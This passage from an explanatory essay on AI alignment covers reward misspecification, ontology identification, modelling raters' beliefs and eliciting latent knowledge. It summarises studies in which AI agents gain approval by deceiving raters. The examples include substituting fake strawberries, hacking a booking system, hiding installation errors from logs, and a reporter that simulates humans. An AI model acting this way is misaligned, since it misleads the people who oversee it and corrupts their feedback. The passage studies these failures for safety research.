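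"Strawberry" has the same problem. We can sort events into four kinds by asking whether the object is a strawberry and whether the rater believes it is. We get the same four kinds by asking whether the rater believes it is a strawberry and whether her belief is right.

| Kind of event | Strawberry? | Does she believe it is one? | Is she right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry that she recognises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
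| Strawberry that she misses | Yes | No | No |
| Fake that fools her | No | Yes | No |
| Other object | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a learner's basic terms were "believed", meaning that the rater thinks an object is a strawberry, and "right", meaning that the rater's judgment is correct. The learner would have to define a strawberry as something that is "believed and right, or not believed and not right". A rule against disjunctive properties would then exclude the property of being a strawberry but keep the rater's belief, which is a basic term whether the other basic term is "right" or "strawberry".

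Lewis's ban on redundancy helps a little. Two yes-or-no terms can distinguish four kinds of event only if each term is true of exactly two kinds. "It is a strawberry or she takes it for one" is true of three kinds, so it can't be one of the two terms. But "she is right" is true of two kinds, so the ban doesn't exclude the vocabulary in which being a strawberry is a disjunctive property.

A stricter designer might ask whether a property is disjunctive in itself, whatever words people use for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this question is hard to make precise. Anything that is a strawberry is necessarily also "a strawberry and red, or a strawberry and not red", and vice versa. If properties that necessarily have the same instances are the same property, as Lewis held, then every property is disjunctive. Avoiding this result requires a theory that distinguishes properties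 more finely. The most popular kind gives properties a structure like that of sentences, but its obvious formulation leads to a contradiction, the Russell–Myhill paradox. Consistent alternatives exist, but they are recent and technical, so a designer who adds "no disjunctions" to a learning algorithm can't assume that the instruction has a definite meaning.

### Why prefer natural properties at all?

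In 2018 Shamik Dasgupta asked why anyone should prefer natural properties, even if philosophers agreed on which properties are natural. The question is awkward because every answer seems to have a grue-like counterpart. Sider uses "shmatural" for properties that stand to natural ones as grue stands to green. If a realist says that scientists should look for simple laws stated in natural terms, Dasgupta can define another relation, "shmould", and say that scientists shmould look for simple laws stated in shmatural terms. He repeatedly stresses that such relations are easy to define. He accepts that people should theorise in natural terms, but he explains this by human interests, and a realist wants an explanation that doesn't depend on them.

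Sider begins his reply by asking when a matter is not objective. Some bars sell an "appletini" in a V-shaped glass and call it a martini. Whether it is a martini isn't an objective matter, because English speakers could have used the word more narrowly for the same purpose, and neither meaning is more natural than the other. Suppose Mars has only one lithium atom, and define "lithium-minus" as lithium except for that atom. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus. Sider argues that the claim is still objective because lithium-minus is a much less natural property than lithium.

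So a claim loses its objectivity only if it would change from true to false under another meaning that plays the same role and is at least as natural. "Shmould" is much less natural than "should", so the claim that scientists should look for laws is still objective. Dasgupta could object that this defends naturalness by appealing to naturalness. Sider accepts that the defence may not convince a sceptic. He wants to show that a realist can reasonably remain unconvinced by the challenge.

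That may be enough for a person who already sorts emeralds by colour, but a designer needs a machine to have the preference, not only a justification for it. Sider also suggests that the preference is a good one because many simple generalisations in natural terms are true of our world. But "the reward comes whenever the button goes down" is also a simple generalisation in fairly natural terms, and it is true of the learner's training.

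### Useful disjunctions

A ban on disjunctive properties would also exclude some properties that people rely on. In the nineteenth century, the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that "jade" applies to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Something is therefore jade if it is either jadeite or nephrite, but a jeweller can still make reliable generalisations about jade. Many of the properties that designers want, such as helpfulness, are like this. A helpful answer to a cook has almost nothing physically in common with a helpful answer to a programmer.

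Lenny Clapp defended some disjunctive properties in 2001. *The Subset View of Realization*, a paper critical of that view, lists him as a supporter. On the subset view, one property realises another if its causal powers include all of the other's. For example, if two different brain states both make people wince and reach for the painkillers, pain can consist of the powers that the two states share. A disjunctive property is genuine on this approach when its alternatives have causal powers in common, so jade is a genuine property if jadeite and nephrite polish and carve alike.

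The approach clearly rejects the property "it is a strawberry or the rater takes it for one", because there is almost nothing that all its instances can do. Only the real strawberries can feed someone, and only the objects that the rater takes for strawberries can make her press the button.

If the missed strawberries are rare, the verdict is less certain. Molina Marchese (2024) argues that some disjunctive properties are natural kinds because they are homeostatic property clusters, groups of features that keep occurring together because something holds them together. Recognised strawberries and successful fakes share a colour, a shape and a pattern of seeds, because anyone who makes a fake must copy the features the rater checks. They form a cluster of things that look like strawberries to her, and the cluster becomes tighter as the fakes improve.

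### Approval passes the same tests

These tests can remove grue-like properties and, in most versions, the disjunctive property. They do much less against the simpler rivals.

| Property | "Or" in its ordinary description? | Definition in the terms of physics | Causal powers that its instances share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a strawberry | No | Very long | Nourishing someone, tasting of strawberry |
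| It is a strawberry or the rater takes it for one | Yes | Longer than either part | Almost none |
| The rater takes it for a strawberry | No | Very long, since it describes a brain | Leading her to press |
| The button goes down | No | Much shorter | Closing a circuit |

If naturalness is measured by length of definition, the press is much more natural than the strawberry, because a switch closing is a simple mechanical event and a strawberry is the fruit of a particular plant with a long evolutionary history. The rater's belief is harder to rank. "Takes it for a strawberry" contains the concept of a strawberry, which could be a reason to call it less natural than the strawberry, but a test based on which properties define which others depends on the same unsettled theory as a ban on disjunctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who think the mind is not physical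 may count relations such as judgement as perfectly natural, so they could rank the rater's judgement above the fruit.

Before $t$, no observation favours grue over green, so a fixed preference for green lasts. But ratings favour approval over strawberries whenever the rater makes a mistake. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of strawberries. If the strawberry hypothesis gives a 3% chance of a press for a plastic fake and the belief hypothesis gives 99%, each such press divides the odds by 33, so two are enough to cancel the initial preference. To survive training, a preference must either be strong enough to outweigh all the mistakes in the data or be a prohibition, which no amount of data can overturn.

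A different ranking might do better than Lewis's. Dorr and Hawthorne point out that philosophers have used naturalness for many purposes, including explaining similarity, laws of nature and reference, and that perhaps no single ranking can serve them all. Brian Weatherson gives an example in which two purposes call for different rankings. Being an electron is more natural than being green, but people can generalise more safely from a few green emeralds than they could from the mass of a few electrons before they knew that electrons were a natural kind. A designer needs only a ranking that gets a learner to generalise as people intend, and there is no particular reason to expect a ranking that suits physics to do that best.

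### Finding the strawberry inside a learned model

A designer could try to point at one property inside the learner instead of writing a general rule. A capable learner builds a model of its surroundings during training, and ontology identification is the problem of finding the intended property in that model. Arbital's example is a machine that should make as much diamond as possible, where the designers define diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. If the machine then learns nuclear physics, its model consists of protons, neutrons and electrons, and no longer has "carbon atom" as a basic term. The definition works only if something connects "carbon atom" to nuclei with six protons.

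John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described a related difficulty in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*. People's values concern latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly. The rater wants a real strawberry on the pedestal, so a fake would fail by her standards even if she never found out. But that strawberry is a variable in her model of the world. To give a machine her goal, the designer has to find the matching variable in the machine's model, which may contain several candidates or none. For example, if she had asked for a berry, a model that used the botanical definition would include bananas and exclude strawberries.

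Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the main reason to expect a match. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an online introduction to AI alignment, quotes its prediction that many kinds of mind "will learn to use approximately the same high-level abstract objects/concepts". The example given is "tree", a concept that even an alien looking at Earth would probably find useful. Wentworth argues that most details of a system make no difference far from it. A box of gas contains trillions of molecules, but its temperature and pressure account for nearly all of its effects elsewhere, so any mind that wants to predict those effects has a reason to use temperature and pressure.

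According to the introduction, the hypothesis should hold for many concepts but not all. A mind much more capable than ours might use concepts that we lack, just as physics students now use "voltage", a concept nobody had 500 years ago. Other concepts depend on how human brains work. A mind without our circuits for love and laughter may struggle to learn those concepts, and kindness, helpfulness and honour may be less natural than they seem to people. Researchers have found features inside neural networks for specific people and places, including the Golden Gate Bridge, but they can't interpret many other features. Better methods may explain these, or the networks may use different concepts from ours.

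If the hypothesis is true, a capable learner probably has a concept of a strawberry, but by the same argument it probably also has a concept of the rater's belief. When the object affects the press only through her belief, that belief summarises everything about the object that matters for the press, much as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. So if the hypothesis is true, the intended property is easier to find, but the learner still has no reason from the hypothesis to pursue it.

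### Categories that people share

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*, part of his exchange with Hibbard about smiling faces, retells a story, whose source he could not trace, about a neural network trained to detect camouflaged tanks. The network worked on the test photographs but then failed, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days. "Cloudy" is probably about as natural a property as "contains a tank", so a network that preferred natural properties could still have learned it.

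Hibbard's appeal to classifications people share resembles Goodman's answer to his own riddle. Goodman held that people should generalise with "green" because it is entrenched in their usage and "grue" isn't. Language models now have something like entrenchment, since they learn from an enormous amount of human text before anyone rates their answers. According to *What Values May an AI Learn?*, starting from human reasoning probably contributes a lot to current models being mostly nice.

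This strengthens Hibbard's side of the argument about smiley faces. A system trained on millions of descriptions of happy people is unlikely to settle on tiny drawings as the simplest account of them. But the same text also contains many descriptions of people pleasing, flattering and fooling one another, so a learner gets the concept "what she would approve of" as well as "strawberry", and the two are equally entrenched. Yudkowsky's second objection, that a capable machine could manufacture the signs of happiness, therefore still stands.

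### Forbidding concepts that involve the rater

Because approval is a legitimate concept, a designer might exclude it by its subject matter. The designer would forbid the learner to use any concept that relies on a model of the rater, so the learner would have to explain the rater's button presses using only facts about the object being rated.

This rule is close to the philosophical notion of an intrinsic property. In Lewis's account, a property is intrinsic if two perfect duplicates can never differ in it. Owning a dog is not intrinsic, because a duplicate of a dog owner might have no dog. Fooling the rater is not intrinsic either, because a plastic strawberry in front of her may fool her while an identical one in a drawer does not. A learner restricted to intrinsic properties of the object could not use the rater's belief, the press, or a disjunction that contains either.

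However, the restriction also excludes properties the learner needs. A strawberry's being on the pedestal is a relation, not an intrinsic property, so the designer would have to allow some relations and not others. An answer is helpful because of what it does for its reader, so a learner that isn't allowed to represent that reader can hardly learn what helpfulness is.

Yudkowsky objects that a long enough list of the object's features can implicitly model the rater, which reintroduces the forbidden concept. The rule cannot detect this because each item on the list describes only the object.

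The prohibition still makes the rival property harder to learn. In the earlier example, a model of the rater that took 10,000 extra bits to describe became worthwhile after about 67,000 events. If describing it as a list of object features took 30,000 instead, it would become worthwhile after about 201,000 events. This delay could matter for a short training run, and it gives more time for other measures. It doesn't change which property the learner ends up preferring if training goes on long enough.

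*What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests related precautions, such as keeping the system from learning about reward or how developers train AI systems, and leaving the people who give the reward out of its world model. These precautions would be difficult to apply to a language model that learns from text about people, including text about AI training.

### Honesty and what the user believes

*What Values May an AI Learn?* applies the general argument about fit to a hypothetical chatbot with three parts. An actor proposes a reply, a world model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic reads the world model's internal state and predicts the reward. If the predicted reward is high, the chatbot sends the reply. Otherwise the actor tries again. The user rewards replies that look harmless, helpful and honest to her. What the chatbot pursues therefore depends on what the critic learns to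 compute.

A reply is honest if it matches what the world model represents as true. The world model probably computes any mismatch already, because users tend to react badly to statements they can tell are false. The critic could therefore learn fairly easily to lower its score when there is a mismatch.

That pattern has exceptions. Some false replies go unnoticed and earn a high reward, which weakens the critic's link between honesty and reward. Some honest replies earn a low reward because the user mistakenly thinks they are false. The world model also represents the user's beliefs, which it needs to predict her response, and it probably compares the reply with them too. A critic that uses this second comparison predicts the reward better. The two comparisons seem about equally complex, so the introduction concludes that "say what the user believes" would replace honesty, or that the critic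 might never learn honesty.

Suppose the user is wrong about 5% of the questions and always rewards the answer she believes. A critic that rewards honesty then mispredicts 50 out of 1,000 ratings, and listing those exceptions takes about 286 bits. The learner would prefer honesty only if it were simpler than user belief by more than that many bits, and the required margin grows with every further rating.

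Whether honesty is the simpler property for the critic to learn depends on what the rest of the system already represents. In this chatbot, the world model already represents what the user believes in order to predict her responses, so the critic only has to use that representation. If a network had to build its model of the user from the reward alone, honesty could be much simpler. There is one world to represent but many users, and predicting what a particular person believes about chemistry seems to require both some chemistry and some knowledge of what she has read.

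According to the introduction, other intended properties do no better. "Do what the user wants" means something like doing what she would like if she knew all the consequences. That is more complicated than predicting whether she will like a reply, and it predicts the reward less well. The introduction also warns against trusting intuitions about which solution a learning process will find, with an example from Yudkowsky. Some biologists once believed that evolution could lead animals to restrain their breeding for the good of the group. But when Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect groups for small populations in the laboratory, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae.

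The introduction includes two caveats. First, the analysis of honesty should be treated with caution, because a real critic may learn a messy collection of patterns that no human concept describes. Second, current language models do not work like the chatbot, because they have no separate critic that starts from scratch and they begin with the habits of human reasoning.

### Does training select the best-fitting property?

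Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, disputes the inference that a system will pursue whatever best predicts its reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, but doesn't automatically become the system's goal. On this view, what matters is which concepts a network learns first and what it does with them. Both depend on its inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make some patterns easier to learn than others.

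On this argument, the strawberry system can recognise strawberries early in training but has no useful model of the rater. It gets its first rewards by fetching strawberries, so training strengthens the computations for recognising and fetching them. By the time it learns how the button works, it chooses actions that lead to strawberries, and pressing the button itself does not. If it never tries pressing the button, it never receives the reward that would reinforce doing so, and the better-fitting property stays unused even though it would earn more.

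The argument works best for rare, deliberate actions, such as building a robot to press the button, and is weaker for small errors that happen by chance. A chatbot that varies its replies will sometimes say something false that the user believes, without any plan to deceive her, and the reward then strengthens whatever produced the false statement. *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes this process in explaining how honesty weakens in the critic. Even a system that cares about honesty has other patterns that affect its choices and sometimes outweigh honesty.

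Turner and Quintin Pope also cite humans as evidence. Human brains learn from reward signals too, but most people come to care about their friends and their work, and few want only the signal. The introduction replies that human brains have special machinery for this. According to the theory it favours, imagining that someone would disapprove produces an immediate negative reward, even if the person is unlikely to find out. That would explain why most people hesitate to lie even when sure they won't be caught. The introduction suggests that psychopaths get very little of this negative reward and mostly follow social norms only when it benefits them. Nobody knows how to build an equivalent into an AI system. But the reply rests on one theory of human motivation, and the introduction concedes that we still lack a good theory of how human preferences work.

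The behaviour of current language models doesn't settle the dispute. On Turner's view, a model with human concepts will often keep using them under training. According to the introduction, current models are mostly nice, but this is largely due to the human text they were trained on, and its influence will probably fade as developers do more reinforcement learning. The two views differ on what happens to a concept such as honesty during long training on ratings that sometimes punish it.

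They agree more than this suggests about what a designer could do. One of the introduction's own proposals is to teach the system good values early and then stop training the critic before it comes to value reward directly. This relies on Turner's premise that the order of learning matters. But a critic that stops learning keeps its mistakes. If it has already learned "looks like a strawberry", later ratings of plastic fakes that someone has cut open can't correct it.

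## Modelling what the rater sees and believes

A rater who cares only about real strawberries may approve of a plastic one because she thinks it is real. Her approval still correctly expresses how she values a real strawberry. If the designers knew what she believed, they could credit her approval to a real strawberry instead of the plastic one. To do this, they need a belief model, which describes what the rater believes happened given what she observed.

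Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking software and puts her name on someone else's reservation. The user sees that she has a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a similar case from a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp.

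### Approval as an expected value

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe such ratings mathematically. Let $s$ be everything that happens in one attempt at the task, and let the return $G(s)$ be its total value to the rater. She sees only an observation $o = O(s)$, and several different courses of events can produce the same observation. Her belief $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability she gives to each of them after seeing $o$. She then scores the observation by the return she expects:

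$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

When the rater compares observations $o$ and $o'$, she prefers $o$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(V(o) - V(o')))$, where $\beta$ measures how consistently she picks the one she scores higher. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with expected returns in place of actual ones.

A standard reward model leaves out her beliefs and treats each comparison as a verdict on what actually happened. With unlimited data, it learns

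$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = V(O(s))$$

up to a constant, provided that the same events always look the same to her. A policy trained on this score maximises its average, the expected approval $J_{\text{obs}}$, whereas the designers want a high average of $G$, the true return $J$. Lang and colleagues show that the same thing happens under direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

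Suppose that an honest attempt to fetch a strawberry succeeds 70% of the time. A real strawberry is worth 1 and an empty pedestal 0. A plastic copy is worth −0.5, because people will act on the false belief that they have a strawberry. The rater is 95% sure that whatever looks like a strawberry is one, so she scores it at

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-0.5) = 0.925$$

An honest system leaves the pedestal empty when it fails. A concealing system puts a plastic copy there.

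| | Honest system | Concealing system |
|---|---|---|
| After a success (70%) | Real strawberry, worth 1 | Real strawberry, worth 1 |
| After a failure (30%) | Empty pedestal, worth 0 | Plastic copy, worth −0.5 |
| True return | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Expected approval | 0.7 × 0.925 = 0.6475 | 0.925 |

Training on approval therefore favours concealment, even though concealment leaves the rater worse off by her own standards. She isn't unusually gullible, since her 95% estimate is too low for the honest system, whose strawberries are all real. It is too high only for the concealing system, which delivers real ones 70% of the time.

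### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the rater's errors in each direction. For a given course of events, the overestimation error is how far her score exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error is how far it falls short:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)) \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

Averaging these over everything a policy does gives $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$. They then define two failures by comparison with a reference policy:

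- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ and higher expected approval.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ and a lower true return.

A policy engages in deceptive inflation if it makes the rater overestimate its results and gains approval overall, whether or not it intends to deceive. Overjustification means giving up too much to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The supervisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

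Their main theorem compares a policy that is best for true return, but not for approval, with one that is best for approval, but not for true return. If the same events always look the same to the rater, the approval-seeking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the other policy. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

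The approval-seeking policy has higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lower $J$, which makes the left-hand side larger. The right-hand side can be larger only if $\bar{E}^+$ rises or $\bar{E}^-$ falls. A rise in $\bar{E}^+$ together with higher approval is deceptive inflation, and a fall in $\bar{E}^-$ together with a lower return is overjustification.

In the strawberry case, concealment raises the difference between approval and return from −0.0525 to 0.375. The increase comes entirely from overestimation, which rises from 0 to 0.4275, so it is due to deceptive inflation alone.

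A more doubtful rater gives the system a reason to overjustify. Suppose she is only 60% sure that a strawberry is real, so she scores it at 0.4. The system can prove the strawberry is real by cutting it open, but this damages the fruit and lowers its worth to 0.9.

| What the system does | True return | Expected approval |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves strawberries whole and admits failures | 0.70 | 0.28 |
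| Leaves strawberries whole and conceals failures | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Cuts strawberries open and admits failures | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Cuts strawberries open and conceals failures | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The policy with the most approval has the lowest true return and shows both failures. It damages good fruit by cutting it to remove the rater's doubts, and it still uses plastic fruit when it fails. A real rater might notice that only the fakes arrive uncut, but her beliefs are fixed in the model.

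Lang and colleagues give two examples in which an AI agent installs two software packages and the rater sees only a log. In the first, the agent can send error messages somewhere the log doesn't record. If the rater thinks a missing message probably means the agent skipped the package, the agent gets a better rating by hiding errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message by default, but the agent can turn on a long report that the rater would rather not read. If she doubts that an installation with no message succeeded, the agent produces the report anyway.

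For each example, they calculated the level of belief at which the agent's behaviour should change, then trained agents at many levels. The results matched the prediction in every case in the example with hidden errors and in all but four cases in the other. The environments were tiny and the rater was simulated, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't measure how often people are misled.

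### More doubt is not enough

A more suspicious rater can still reward concealment more than honesty. Let $b$ be the probability she gives to an apparent strawberry being real, so that she scores it at $1.5b - 0.5$. The concealing system gets this score every time and the honest system gets it 70% of the time, so concealment earns more whenever the score is positive, which happens when $b$ is above one third. Even at $b = 0.7$, the correct probability for the concealing system, concealment earns 0.55 on average and honesty earns 0.385.

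Below one third, she scores an apparent strawberry lower than an empty pedestal, and the system does best by delivering nothing. So honest work doesn't earn the highest reward at any fixed level of suspicion.

The incentive disappears if her belief depends on which policy she is rating. If she knows that a system conceals its failures, she scores its apparent strawberries at 0.55. If she knows that a system is honest, she scores its strawberries at 1, so its expected approval is 0.70. Approval then equals true return for both systems, and the honest one gets more of it. Lang and colleagues prove that this holds generally for a rater who knows the exact policy, understands the environment and reasons perfectly, though they call the case unrealistic. Such a rater could give correct feedback without looking at the pedestal, since she could work out the policy's average return in advance.

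Designers could partly do this by inspecting a sample of each new policy's deliveries and telling the raters how many were fake. But this helps only when they compare whole policies. If a training algorithm rewards each delivery separately, a fake still scores 0.55 and an empty pedestal scores 0, so the system learns to use more fakes.

### What the ratings leave open

The designers could instead leave the rater as she is and give the learner a model of her beliefs. The learner would then look for values that explain her scores, given what she believed. Let $u$ be the value of a real strawberry and $w$ the value of a fake. Her score for an apparent strawberry tells the learner that

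$$0.95u + 0.05w = 0.925$$

The true values, $u = 1$ and $w = -0.5$, fit this equation, but so do $u = 0.9$ and $w = 1.4$. A system that used the second pair would prefer making fakes. More ratings of the same view only repeat the equation, so they can't rule that pair out.

Lang and colleagues describe return functions that predict exactly the same ratings as feedback-compatible. If $\mathbf{B}$ is the matrix of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each observation, every feedback-compatible return function has the form

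$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \quad \text{where } \mathbf{B}G' = 0$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a difference in values that cancels out in every rating. $G'$ must also be a return that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. The ambiguity is the set of all such differences. No learning algorithm can remove it using the ratings alone, and some return functions compatible with the ratings lead to worse policies than maximising approval does.

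Another kind of observation can remove the ambiguity. Suppose that in dim light the rater is only 50% sure that an apparent strawberry is real, and scores it at 0.25. This gives the learner a second equation, $0.5u + 0.5w = 0.25$, and the only solution to both is $u = 1$ and $w = -0.5$. This works even if she never identifies a fake correctly, as long as her confidence varies and the learner knows how it varies.

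In practice, the learner's model of the rater's beliefs will be slightly wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the belief matrix causes only a small error in the inferred returns. The size of that error depends on how much her beliefs differ between observations. Suppose she is 95% confident in good light, but the designers put the figure at 94.5%. With the dim-light ratings as the second equation, the inferred gap between a real strawberry and a fake is 1.52 instead of 1.5. If she had been 94% sure in dim light, the same mistake would double the inferred gap to 3.

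Lang and colleagues also tried the approach in four versions of the installation examples, giving the learner the simulated rater's exact beliefs. Standard training failed to find the best policy in all four, and belief-aware training found it in three. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because the learner could not use the ratings to distinguish a successful installation with error messages switched off from an ordinary successful one. The theory also predicted some ambiguity in one of the three successes, and they attribute that success to luck.

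### Beliefs about what the system can do

People can also be wrong about how a system's actions affect the world. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, study this for a user who writes a reward instead of rating outcomes. In their example, a system can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, after which the system can do nothing more. The user mistakes each switch for the other. Any reward she would accept as correct makes the system press the switch she believes is safe, which leads to the unsafe state.

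Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward that works both in the user's picture of the system and in reality. Her expectations, such as "reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one", apply in both. They propose inferring these expectations from the reward she wrote and a model of her beliefs. People can't list all their expectations, partly because they don't think of outcomes they consider impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

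The example depends on the paper's formalism, which attaches a reward to an action taken in a state, so only pressing a switch can be rewarded. A reward for arriving in the safe state would lead the system to the right switch whatever the user believed. But this fix requires a way to detect arrival that doesn't depend on the user's belief. A rater who saw only which switch the system pressed would still approve of the wrong one.

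### The rater's own features

Lang and Forré replace beliefs about complete courses of events with beliefs about features, because nobody looking at a pedestal assigns a probability to every possible arrangement of the room. Features are the higher-level properties a person cares about. For code, these might be whether it works, how simple it is and whether it has a security hole.

Their belief model has four parts:

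- The feature set lists the properties that matter to the rater.
- The ontology $\lambda(s)$ gives how strongly each feature is really present in $s$. It is the rater's own property ontology, applied without mistakes.
- The feature belief $\epsilon(o)$ gives how strongly the rater believes each feature to be present after observing $o$.
- The set of valid rewards contains every way of valuing the features that the designers consider possible.

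If the vector $R$ holds the value she places on each feature, then the true return and her rating are

$$G(s) = \langle \lambda(s), R \rangle \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R \rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding the results. Both equations are linear in $R$, so the belief model is a linear map from values to ratings. The learner finds an $R$ that reproduces the ratings and then uses it with $\lambda$ to score what really happened.

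A model of the rater's beliefs is useful only if it is easier to specify than the return itself. Lang and Forré point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" always fits, because it can assume the rater believes each observation is exactly as good as she rates it. But the designers could write down this model's ontology only if they already knew how good everything is.

Ambiguity remains when some change to $R$ leaves every rating the same but alters the true return. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no valid reward allows this. A sufficient condition is that every real combination of features, $\lambda(s)$, is a weighted sum of the combinations the rater believes are present, $\epsilon(o)$. This condition requires that if a bad feature can ever occur, the rater sometimes believes it is present.

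They illustrate this with a rater who judges code and misses a security hole. Suppose she gives the code a score of 1 for working. If she never notices a hole in any of the code she sees, her ratings are consistent with any value for security holes, including a positive one. Suppose she then notices a hole in a second working program and scores it at −4. The learner correctly models her as having seen a hole only in the second program, so it can infer that she values a hole at −5 and correct the first program's score from 1 to −4.

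A standard reward model that takes the full code as input would learn from the first program that security holes are acceptable, because that program has a hole and a good rating. The belief model lets the learner use the mistaken rating without copying the mistake. But this requires knowing which holes she missed, and in practice nobody has a list of what a rater failed to notice.

### When one belief model can stand in for another

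Designers can't know a rater's features exactly, so Lang and Forré ask when a different model is sufficient. One belief model covers another if, for every valid reward in the second, the first has a valid reward that gives the same returns and ratings. A model that covers the rater's true one can therefore represent anything she might value and the ratings she would give. It has at least as much ambiguity as the true model. If it is complete, any valid reward in it that reproduces the ratings also gives the correct return.

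For example, the rater may think only in terms of real and fake strawberries, while the designers' model distinguishes garden strawberries, wild strawberries, plastic copies and wax copies. Adding the strengths of garden and wild strawberries gives the strength of her "real strawberry", and adding those of the plastic and wax copies gives the strength of her "fake". Lang and Forré prove that the designers' model covers hers if the same sums also turn the modelled beliefs into her actual beliefs. They call such a mapping a linear ontology translation that is compatible with beliefs.

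The extra distinctions can cause ambiguity. If the rater can't tell garden strawberries from wild ones, a higher value for one can cancel out a lower value for the other in all her ratings. The designers can prevent this by allowing only rewards that value the two equally.

Lang and Forré work through a similar case with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid that the rater sees from below. She can't tell whether the hand is in the upper or the lower row, so a reward of 1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image leaves her ratings unchanged. The ambiguity disappears if the designers assume that rotating or reflecting the grid makes no difference to her and that only presses can earn a reward. These assumptions supply information that her ratings don't, so if either were false, the designers would confidently infer the wrong reward.

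### Using a large AI model as the belief model

Lang and Forré suggest taking both the ontology and the feature beliefs from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. Its internal activity while it reads a full record of events would serve as $\lambda$. Its activity while it imitates the rater's understanding of an observation would serve as $\epsilon$. The procedure has two steps:

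1. Train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to predict the rater's scores from $\epsilon(o)$.
2. Apply the same weights to $\lambda(s)$ to score what really happened, and use these scores as the reward.

The designers wouldn't have to identify the rater's features, because the method needs only that a linear translation to them exists. As support, Lang and Forré cite research on sparse autoencoders, which linearly convert a network's internal activity into features people can interpret. The foundation model must also be very capable. If the rater cares whether a mathematical proof is correct, the model has to represent whether it is, even when the rater can't tell.

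Lang and Forré consider imitating the rater the most speculative part of their proposal and offer three ways to attempt it. If the rater's only disadvantage is missing information, the same model can simply read what she saw. If she also understands less than the model does, designers could prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. But a prompt might change the model's answers without changing its internal activity. Lang and Forré note that other researchers have sometimes been able to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, even while the model gives a false answer.

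When missing information is the only problem, the proposal is close to ordinary training, except that the reward model is given only what the rater saw while it learns from her ratings, and the full record when it scores the policy. This prevents it from linking her approval directly to events hidden from her, but the learned weights may still be wrong for those events.

Lang and Forré did not test any of this. They call for experiments, starting with simulated raters whose features and beliefs the experimenters know. Their theory also has a gap when the ratings are comparisons, because comparisons determine scores only up to a constant. The constant is harmless if the strengths of all features always add up to the same total, but in the internal activity of foundation models they usually don't.

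### Asking the system what happened

If the system represents whether the strawberry is real, it might be easier to ask it than to model the rater. Dragan thinks this is promising but says current models are too inconsistent. She asked a model whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real happiness was too hard to provide. It answered no when she asked for an explanation and yes when she asked for only a yes or no.

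*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center (ARC) report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a more basic obstacle than inconsistency. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. A person watching the video would see nothing wrong, but the system might represent the theft internally in order to predict the effects of its actions.

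ARC's proposal is to train a reporter, a second component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers in cases they can check. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- A direct translator finds what the system represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that.

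The translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. When the training answers contain human mistakes, the simulator fits them better, just as the rater's belief about the strawberry predicts presses better than the strawberry itself does. After the theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. A reward based on the simulator's answers would have the same fault as the original approval, because it would depend on what people believe about the diamond and not on whether it is still there.

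Bringing in better-informed people only gives the reporter someone else to simulate. Preferring simple reporters might not help either. If the system's concepts differ from people's, as in ontology identification, translating between them could be more complicated than simulating a person. To test ideas, one ARC researcher proposed a training method, then another looked for a plausible situation in which it would still produce a human simulator.

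ARC ran a prize competition in early 2022 and gave prizes to 32 of the 197 proposals it received, but none solved the problem. Lang and colleagues still described it as unsolved in 2024. They explained that asking the system what it believes may remove the need for their own approach, modelling the rater's beliefs, but that someone then has to extract the system's beliefs and translate them into human terms.

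### Experiments on extracting what a model represents

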